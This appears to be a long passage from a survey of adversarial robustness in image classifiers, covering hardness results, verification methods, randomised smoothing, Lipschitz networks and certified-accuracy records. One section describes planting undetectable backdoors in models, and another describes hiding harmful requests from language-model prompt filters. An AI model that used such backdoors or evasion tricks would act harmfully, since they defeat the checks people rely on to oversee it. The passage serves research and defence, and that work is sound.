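Real images are much more concentrated than that. Suppose a class of CIFAR-10-sized images, which have 3,072 pixel values, occupied only half the range of each value. U would then be 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε exceeded about 18. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.031 per pixel value allows a perturbation length of only about 1.7. The guarantee is also much weaker when the threat model limits each pixel separately, as in the panda example.

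Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a large number of pixels does not by itself make a problem harder to defend. Enlarging a digit by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels increases the perturbation needed to fool every classifier by the same factor. Enlarged digits with 3,136 pixels were far harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 values, which vary in more complicated ways. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed", because every problem has some limit on robustness and nobody knows the properties of real images well enough to calculate it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the geometric approach to networks with random parameters.

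### How much data robust learning needs

Even when a robust classifier exists, there may be too little training data to find it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes, each a cloud of points in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. In each coordinate, the noise is larger than the typical difference between the classes by a factor that grows as d^(1/4). One labelled example is still enough for 99% accuracy, because slight evidence from thousands of coordinates adds up.

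Robust accuracy requires the number of examples to grow roughly as ε²√d, where ε limits the change to each coordinate. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. After a few examples, a learner's estimate of each coordinate of θ is weak. If those estimates are smaller than ε, the attacker can cancel them all, and the learner then cannot tell the two classes apart. More examples strengthen the estimates until the attacker can no longer cancel them.

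The penalty is moderate, since four times as many coordinates require about twice as many examples. It can disappear for other kinds of data. If every pixel is either black or white, rounding each value to the nearer extreme undoes any small perturbation, and a classifier that does this needs no more data than an ordinary one. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may explain why early defences did so well on them. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all the altered training images but only 47% of the altered test images. A shortage of data could cause that gap, though Yang and colleagues' results with dropout suggest that training methods also contribute.

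Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a list of N candidates includes a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to find a good one grows only with log N, because each example counts against the candidates that fail on it. Even 2ᵈ candidates require only on the order of d examples, which makes data look like a smaller obstacle. But checking 2ᵈ candidates one by one takes far too long when d is large.

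### Classifiers that exist but are hard to find

Learning a robust classifier can take an impractical amount of computation even when it takes few examples. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that a simple method learns easily when there is no attacker, and for which few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier. But to learn a robust classifier, any algorithm that uses only averages over the data needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the data's dimension. Such algorithms include gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks.

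Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to every fast algorithm by assuming that a certain code is secure. The argument uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a longer string that no fast program can tell from a random one. Suppose one class consists of random 200-bit strings and the other of strings generated from 100-bit seeds. At most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings come from the generator, so a typical random string differs from all of them in many places. Checking whether an input is close to any generated string would therefore be accurate and very robust. But a classifier that did this quickly would break the generator. This adds a fifth case to the original list of four, in which a robust classifier exists but no fast program can run it.

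They then used a generator with a secret key. Anyone with the key can separate the classes quickly, so a fast, robust classifier exists. But a learner without the key cannot find it. Finally, they added one small feature that reveals the label. This makes ordinary learning trivial, because a classifier can just read that feature, but an attacker can erase the feature with a small change.

The proof relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is roughly that nobody can quickly tell which numbers are perfect squares modulo the product of two large primes without knowing the primes. Any fast method for factoring large numbers would make this assumption false, and a large enough quantum computer could run one.

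These tasks have a code deliberately built into them, and nobody has shown that photographs contain anything similar. Computationally hard problems can also help the defender, just as they help ciphers protect messages. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a task and a classifier for which adversarial examples exist, but an attacker with limited computation is much less likely to find them.

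### Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network

A defender may want to prove that an existing classifier has no adversarial examples near a given input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, x). They argued that finding an input that satisfies given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. This means anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but a fast method of finding answers would also solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

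The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute whether a clause with inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃ holds:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if any input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network computes "not c" as 1 − c and adds the results for all n clauses. An input that makes the total equal n solves the puzzle.

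The original proof used a check meant to force each real-valued input close to 0 or 1, but the check also accepted 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired this step in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer.

The result affects attackers as well as defenders, since attackers are searching for a counterexample. But a counterexample is quick to check once found, while a defender may have no short proof that none exists.

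NP-completeness describes the hardest networks to verify, and a trained network may be much easier. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of networks that size, which were prototypes of a collision-avoidance system for drones. Many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that the method often does not need to split a ReLU into its two cases. Designers can also avoid the problem by limiting how fast the network's output can change. A certificate then takes only one run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

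Gokavarapu and colleagues go further than NP-completeness, stating that any verifier that always settles the question must take exponential time on some networks. Their argument covers only verifiers that examine a network's linear pieces one by one. A proof for every possible verifier would also show that P does not equal NP, which is still an open problem.

Other bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) described how lower bounds on running time follow from the hypothesis. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs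 within days. Any bound on verification time that depended on the hypothesis is now unsupported. NP-completeness did not depend on the hypothesis, so it still stands. The refutation does not provide a practical verifier, because a running time that grows more slowly than exponentially can still be far too long.

### Backdoors and filters

Cryptography also limits what an inspector can learn about a model from an untrusted supplier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how to add a hidden check for a digital signature to an existing classifier. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the classifier changes its answer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, so an inspector with black-box access cannot find any input on which the altered and original models differ. The method requires only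 that secure digital signatures exist.

An inspector with white-box access, who can read the program, would notice the signature check. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues tampered with the random numbers used in training. Their method applies to certain simple models whose internal features are random and fixed before training. The supplier draws those features from a distribution with a hidden pattern, and can then change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Under an assumption related to the hardness of problems on high-dimensional grids, no fast test can tell this model from an honestly trained one, even given all its parameters and training data.

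This is a problem for certificates too, because a sound verifier must never certify the backdoored model as robust. Since no fast program can tell the models apart, a fast verifier must refuse to certify nearly all the honest ones, even if they are robust. The proof does not cover ordinary deep networks, in which training changes every layer. A buyer can avoid the problem by training the model or supplying the random numbers.

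Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about filters for language models in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Many developers use a small, fast filter to screen prompts before they reach a larger model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing time to solve, however many processors work on them. If such puzzles exist, then for some models an attacker can hide a harmful request in a prompt so that the model can recover it, but no filter with much less computing time than the model can tell the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which filtering the model's answers is infeasible.

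They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorem covers only particular models and filters that are weaker than the model they protect. A developer could give the filter as much computation as the model, or have the model judge the request after working out what it means.

### Human vision

People are the usual counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. Fawzi and colleagues made a geometric argument for this claim by imagining a smooth function that turns random numbers into images. Small changes to those numbers can fool any classifier, and how fast the function varies limits how much the image changes as a result. Bubeck and colleagues question this argument because people seem to classify images robustly with few errors. They suggest that for real images the function must vary so fast that the limit is too large to matter.

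Adversarial changes to images can influence people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed people images for less than a tenth of a second. Perturbations designed to fool several computer models also made people choose the wrong label more often. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. This bias was slight, whereas similar changes can make a computer model confidently wrong.

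Both experiments used perturbations made with computer models, because nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system. Researchers have therefore never tested people with the kind of white-box attack that broke most image defences, and such an attack might work much better. Tsipras and colleagues add that people are less accurate than machines on some image benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore.

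## How robustness guarantees are proved

Verification is hard in the worst case, but defenders can prove useful facts about particular networks. Most of the proofs concern the margin, which is the score a classifier gives the right label minus its highest score for any other label. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes verification as the search for the smallest margin under the allowed changes. Verifiers usually compute only a lower bound on that margin. If the bound is above zero, none of the allowed changes can make the classifier choose a wrong label.

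### Passing intervals through a network

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. A pixel with original value c then lies between c − ε and c + ε. Interval bound propagation uses these intervals to compute intervals for the values in the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it has an interval for every output score.

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, W, and adds constants, b. The output is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at their low ends and inputs with negative weights are at their high ends:

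lowest output = W⁺ · (lowest inputs) + W⁻ · (highest inputs) + b

highest output = W⁺ · (highest inputs) + W⁻ · (lowest inputs) + b

W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU then turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

The true scores always lie inside the resulting intervals. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives two examples of the final check. If the first label's score lies in [0.1, 0.2] and the second's in [0.3, 0.4], the network must choose the second. If the second interval is [0.15, 0.4] instead, the two overlap, and the verifier cannot prove which label the network will choose. The overlap does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the intervals may be wider than the true ranges.

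A tiny network shows how they become too wide. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and two units compute the same thing, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x). The margin is h₁ − h₂ + 0.5. The two units always cancel, so the margin is 0.5 for every x. Interval arithmetic gives a different answer:

- h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1].
- h₁ − h₂ lies in [0 − 1, 1 − 0], which is [−1, 1].
- The margin lies in [−0.5, 1.5].

The lower bound is negative, so the verifier must return "unknown". A margin of −0.5 would require h₁ to be 0 while h₂ is 1, so x would have to be both 0 and 1. The intervals don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same input. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) calls this the dependency problem.

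The errors from interval propagation build up with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) compared a tighter method with a version that used intervals for some of the hidden layers. The intervals loosened the bounds by up to 5.6 on a four-layer digit classifier and by up to 792 on a six-layer one. Interval propagation is still popular because it takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary run of the network.

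### Linear bounds

A verifier can avoid much of this error by bounding each quantity with a formula in the original input. Weighted sums are already linear, but a ReLU bends at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The choice of lines depends on the range [l, u] of the ReLU's input, z:

| Range of z | Line below the ReLU | Line above the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 0 | 0 |
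| Never below 0 | z | z |
| Includes both signs | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses these lines. It starts from the margin and works backwards. Where a ReLU adds to the margin, the verifier replaces it with its lower line, and where a ReLU subtracts from the margin, with its upper line. It then rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer and repeats the process until it reaches the input. This produces a formula

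margin ≥ a · x + b

that holds for every allowed x. The smallest value of the right-hand side is easy to find, by setting each pixel to its low end if its coefficient in a is positive and to its high end if it is negative.

In the tiny network x is never below 0, so both lines equal x. The margin becomes x − x + 0.5 = 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

The problem is harder if x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The true margin is still always 0.5, and intervals still give [−0.5, 1.5]. Each ReLU now has the upper line (x + 1)/2 and the lower line αx, so the lower bound on the margin is

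αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (α − 0.5)x

If α is 0 or 1, this falls to −0.5 at one end of the range, which is no better than the interval bound. If α is 0.5, the bound is exactly 0. The α-CROWN method tunes the slopes this way, with an adjustable α for each ReLU. But a bound of 0 does not rule out a tie between the labels, so the answer is still "unknown".

One backward pass takes about as long as calculating a gradient, but the verifier first needs the range of every ReLU's input. The simple method that gives the tightest ranges repeats the backward pass for each earlier layer. Memory is often a greater constraint than time. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed almost 27 GB to bound a batch of 2,048 inputs, although the layer's weights took up only about 4 GB.

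### Splitting into cases

The verifier can settle the harder example by splitting the range of x at 0. Both ReLUs output x when x is between 0 and 1, and both output 0 when x is between −1 and 0. The margin is 0.5 in each case, and the two cases cover every allowed input, so the proof is complete.

In branch and bound, the verifier splits any case whose bounds are too loose, calculates new bounds for each half, and continues until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. A verifier is complete if it always reaches one of these results given enough time, but because the problem is NP-complete, this may take far too long.

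Splitting the input works well for a controller with a few inputs, but not for an image with thousands of pixels. Verifiers for image classifiers usually split a ReLU into two cases instead, one where its input z is at least 0 and one where z is at most 0, as Reluplex did.

The verifier has to use the new condition on z. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a plain linear bound may not become tighter after such a split, because it still allows inputs from the other case. A refinement called β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of z from the bound. Suppose z = x, the linear lower bound on the margin is x + 0.2, and x lies between −1 and 1. In the case where x is at least 0, the plain bound still falls to −0.8, at x = −1. If β is at least 0, then βx is also at least 0 in this case, so x + 0.2 − βx is a valid lower bound too. With β = 1, this bound is 0.2 everywhere, which proves that the margin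 is positive in this case. The verifier tunes β along with the slopes, and a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of cases at once.

These tools also use attacks. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN typically begins with projected gradient descent. If the attack finds no counterexample, the tool calculates linear bounds. If those are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases and attacks those too, since counterexamples may be easier to find there. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

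Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the annual competition capped the total of verifiers' time limits in each benchmark at six hours, or 3.6 minutes per image for a benchmark of 100 images. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. It can handle many network designs, including the transformers used in language models, because it needs only a pair of linear bounds for each operation.

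How much a verifier can prove about a network depends as much on how the network was trained as on which operations it contains. De Palma notes that verifiers cannot prove much about adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, even when attacks on those networks usually fail. Developers who want proofs therefore use certified training, which calculates the loss from a verifier's bounds instead of from an attack, as adversarial training does. This lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Interval bounds usually work better for this than tighter bounds, apparently because they make the loss smoother and so easier to minimise. The resulting networks are less accurate on ordinary images, so newer methods combine the certified and adversarial losses.

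### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network's internals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses any classifier, f, to define a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Strictly, g is defined by a vote over infinitely many copies.

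Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the top label. If p is above one half, g gives the same label to every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Euclidean distance is the overall length of the perturbation, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length is enough to move a single value from one end of the range to the other. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture, it changes each value by less than one step of an 8-bit image file.

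The full theorem also uses an upper bound, q, on the probability of any other label, and the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The usual procedure sets q to 1 − p, which covers the case where one other label has all the remaining probability, and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p).

The proof considers the worst network that fits the observed votes. When an attacker moves the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The votes change most if all of f's errors lie beyond a flat boundary, directly in the attacker's path. A move of length d then reduces the top label's share of the votes to

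Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean. In the example, the top label starts with 99% of the votes:

| Distance moved | Lowest possible share for the top label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

No other network consistent with these votes can be less robust, so the label is guaranteed not to change within a radius of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that a larger radius cannot be certified from these probabilities alone, because the worst-case network would fail just outside this one. A real network may be more robust than its certificate shows.

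Earlier work had used noise similarly. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first such guarantee using inequalities from differential privacy, but the radii it certified were smaller.

### The limit set by sampling

Nobody can calculate the top label's exact probability for a large network, so the certifier has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They then calculated a lower confidence bound that the true probability would fall below in at most 0.1% of runs. For a bound of 0.99, the network must assign the top label to about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

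Even a unanimous vote cannot prove that the probability is 1. If the top label's true probability is p, the chance that it wins all n votes is pⁿ. Setting that chance equal to the permitted failure probability, 0.001, gives a lower bound of 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes the bound is 0.999931, and the largest possible radius is about 3.81σ. More samples raise this limit very slowly:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on the probability | Largest certified radius |
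|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

This is the same calculation as the 3/n rule for random testing, with 6.9 in place of 3 because the confidence is 99.9% instead of 95%. Random trials can rule out attacks here because, by the theorem, average behaviour under noise limits what any small change can do.

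Certification is slow because it needs many samples. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a small CIFAR-10 photograph and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Taking a vote without calculating a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet picture, though the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force the system to abstain, even within the certified radius, by altering an image so that the votes are nearly tied.

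The theorem holds for any f, but the certificate is useful only if f classifies noisy images accurately. Ordinary classifiers are not trained on such images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that developers therefore usually have to train f on them first. They must also choose σ. A larger σ raises the limit on the radius but hides more of the image.

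### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A developer can also build a network whose scores cannot change quickly. Let F(x) be the list of scores for image x. The network has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of images,

length of F(x′) − F(x) ≤ L × length of x′ − x

The certificate that Brau and colleagues describe follows from this inequality in three steps:

1. A perturbation of length d changes the list of scores by a length of at most Ld.
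2. The most efficient way to close the gap between two scores is to lower one and raise the other by the same amount, t. This change has length √(t² + t²), or t√2, and it reduces the margin by 2t. A change of length Ld can therefore reduce the margin by at most √2 · Ld.
3. The label cannot change while √2 · Ld is less than the margin, M, so the certified radius is

R = M / (L√2)

Suppose L is 1 and the two highest scores are 1.0 and 0.4, so the margin is 0.6. The radius is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. At that distance the higher score could fall by 0.3 and the lower one rise by 0.3, leaving both at 0.7.

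A large margin alone does not guarantee a large certified radius. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the margin M 1,000 times larger, but it does the same to the Lipschitz constant L, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

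Almost any network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but a useful certificate needs a small upper bound on it. The simplest bound is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. If each of ten layers can at most double the length of a change, the bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of only 0.0004. The true constant may be much smaller, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction the most.

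Designers therefore build networks from layers that cannot enlarge a change in their input. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. One technique starts with any square matrix θ, subtracts its mirror image across the diagonal, θᵀ, and takes the matrix exponential, exp(θ − θᵀ). The result is always orthogonal, so the training algorithm can adjust θ freely. In two dimensions, the result is a rotation whose angle is set during training.

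The restriction affects the rest of the design too. Image classifiers usually rely on convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that, if the image's edges wrap around, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. Its network uses shifts and orthogonal matrices instead of convolutions. Standard attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies parts of the input by one another. Researchers have designed bounded substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

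Training must also produce large margins, because a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have tiny ones. Training methods commonly penalise the network whenever the margin M is below L√2 · ε, the margin needed to certify a radius of ε.

Randomised smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz limit. If p is the share of noisy copies that receive a given label, then Φ⁻¹(p) cannot change faster than 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original network does. In the earlier example, Φ⁻¹(p) starts at Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and can fall by at most 2 per unit. The input must therefore move a distance of at least 1.16 before Φ⁻¹(p) reaches zero, where the vote is tied.

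### Choosing between the methods

| | Bound propagation and case splitting | Randomised smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Exact proof | Small, chosen chance that a certificate is wrong | Exact proof |
| Cost for each image | A few runs for intervals, up to hours for case splitting | About 100,000 runs | One run |
| Restrictions on the model | Every operation needs known bounds, and training usually has to make proofs easier | Any classifier that copes with noise | Special layers and training for large margins |
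| Changes covered | Any box around the input, and more general linear limits | Euclidean distance with bell-curve noise, other changes with other noise | Mainly Euclidean distance |

The choice of method depends partly on the threat model. Intervals represent a limit on each pixel exactly, but they must enclose a Euclidean limit in a larger box, which loosens the bounds. De Palma notes that smoothing and Lipschitz methods work best for Euclidean limits.

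Converting a certificate from one limit to the other weakens it. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of ε√3,072, or about 55ε. A Euclidean radius of 1.16 therefore covers changes to every value only up to 0.021, which is less than the usual limit of 0.031. A proof for changes of up to 0.031 in every value guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.031, because an attacker could put the whole perturbation into one value.

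All three methods can cover changes other than small shifts in pixel values. The textbook on verification describes how to check whether replacing words with synonyms can change a classifier's verdict on a film review. The verifier gives each word an interval that includes the numerical codes of all its synonyms. Some Lipschitz certificates for text measure a change by the number of edits to the input. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies smoothing to training data whose labels an attacker may change.

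### What each theorem establishes about one image

When a verifier succeeds, it proves that a particular network correctly labels every image whose pixels all lie within ε of those in a given test image. Each test image needs its own proof.

A Lipschitz certificate guarantees that the network gives the same label to every image closer than M/(L√2) to the original, where M is the original image's margin and L is the network's Lipschitz constant. L holds for all inputs, so the developer establishes it once and then needs only the margin of each new image. The calculation does not use the true label, so the certified label may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, describe such a radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest change of class.

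The smoothing theorem applies to the voting classifier, g. The original network, f, may still have adversarial examples well inside the radius. The 0.1% is the chance that unlucky noise during certification produces a label or radius that is wrong for g, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the certificate is right, no change within the radius can alter g's label, however many attempts the attacker makes. Someone who certifies 10,000 images at this setting should expect at most about 10 false certificates, without knowing which ones. A deployed system must also estimate g from a limited number of votes, which adds a separate small chance of returning the wrong label.

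## What proved robustness has delivered

Researchers summarise a classifier's certificates by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly with a certificate of the required size. Its robust accuracy is at least this high and at most its accuracy under attack.

### The record at the end of 2026

De Palma holds most of the records for proved robustness to attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount. The method puts a teacher network through ordinary adversarial training. A student network trains on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds, with a penalty when its internal values stray from the teacher's. Verifying the student networks took up to ten minutes per image, and about 12 days for one set of 50,000 images.

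When the limit is on the overall length of a change, LipNeXt has the best results among networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit. Hu and colleagues enlarged it to 2 billion parameters. Randomised smoothing does better at larger distances. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the ImageNet pictures they tested at a distance of 0.5, and 37% at a distance of 1. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised those figures to 71% and 54% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). Their system uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that is good at removing noise, to clean each noisy copy so that an ordinary classifier can label it.

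In the table, "per value" means the attacker may change each colour value by up to the stated amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Length" means the stated amount limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Rows are comparable only if they use the same images and the same limit.

| Images | Attacker's limit | Method and date | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
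| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | De Palma, February 2026 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Adversarial training, 2024 | – | 74% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | SortNet, 2022 | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | De Palma, February 2026 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 1/255 per value | De Palma, February 2026 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |
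| CIFAR-10 | Length 36/255 | LipNeXt, January 2026 | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | Length 36/255 | LipNeXt, January 2026 | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Length 1 | LipNeXt, January 2026 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Length 1 | Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 | 77% | – | 54% |

SortNet is a network with a Lipschitz limit suited to per-value changes. The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues knew of in October 2026 was 74%.

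For perturbations of length 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet pictures as LipNeXt. But smoothing needs far more computation per picture, and this result also used large existing models, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in resources.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports higher certified accuracy than several smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Its system, HyCAS, adds randomness inside a network as well as to its input. HyCAS reaches 41.1% on ImageNet at a length of 1, below the 54% from 2022, which the paper's comparison leaves out. The paper's figures for older methods are also hard to reconcile with other work. It lists 64.7% for LOT, a Lipschitz method, on CIFAR-10 at a length of 0.25. Hu and colleagues list 64.3% for LOT at 0.14 and 49.5% at 0.28,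 and a network's certified accuracy cannot rise as the length grows.

### What a proof costs

De Palma also tried to verify the teachers. The clean and AutoAttack accuracies cover the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and certified accuracy covers its first 500 images.

| Network | Limit per value | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
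| Student | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the teacher beats the student under attack, but the verifier could not prove any of the teacher's 500 answers safe, so nobody can rule out a better attack that cuts its 41.6% sharply. A better attack could lower the student's accuracy only slightly, because on the full test set, averaged over six training runs, De Palma's certified accuracy at this limit is only 1.35 percentage points below the accuracy under AutoAttack.

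The student gives up 23 points of clean accuracy for this certainty. If attacks are rare, most users would be better off with the teacher, even though its robustness is uncertain. At 2/255, the student loses only about 7 points.

### Progress since 2018

At the most common limit, accuracy under attack has improved much faster than certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 per value, the network that Madry and colleagues published in 2017 scores 44% under AutoAttack, and the best network now scores 74%. Interval training certified 35.0% of images at that limit in 2021, and SortNet reached 40.4% a year later. De Palma's February 2026 comparison lists nothing higher, but it leaves out networks trained on extra generated images, and training on such images can raise SortNet's score.

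Other certified records have risen more steadily. An interval method from 2018 certified 6.1% of the reduced ImageNet pictures against changes of up to 1/255 per value, less than half of De Palma's 14.1%. For CIFAR-10, with changes of length up to 36/255, Hu and colleagues list 61.4% for a 2021 network and 73.2% for LipNeXt, both trained without generated images. Adding generated images to the training data raised LipNeXt's figure to 81.7%.

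More training data may not be enough to close the remaining gap. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. The network that reached 74% trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its designers project that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.

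Larger networks also do better, but the gain can be small for the increase in size. LipNeXt used 2 billion parameters to reach 41.2% on ImageNet at a length of 36/255. BRONet, a 2025 network, reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated images in its training data. The larger network's advantage is clearer at a length of 1, where LipNeXt certified 22.4% and an earlier Lipschitz network certified 14.2%.

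Verification programs have also improved, which their annual competition tracks separately. Le and Cao report in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) that α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in 2026. In the 2025 results, most of the problems it solved took no more than five minutes, and extra time helped little. A competition score measures how many questions a tool can settle about a given set of networks, not whether classifiers in general have become more robust. Cullen and colleagues point out that the competition leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods, and that few studies compare the resources needed to produce different kinds of certificate.

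### A certified label can be wrong

A stable label can still be wrong, as Cullen and colleagues illustrate with a classifier that gives every image the same label, always with 75% of the vote. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, smoothing would certify all its answers out to a distance of 0.34.

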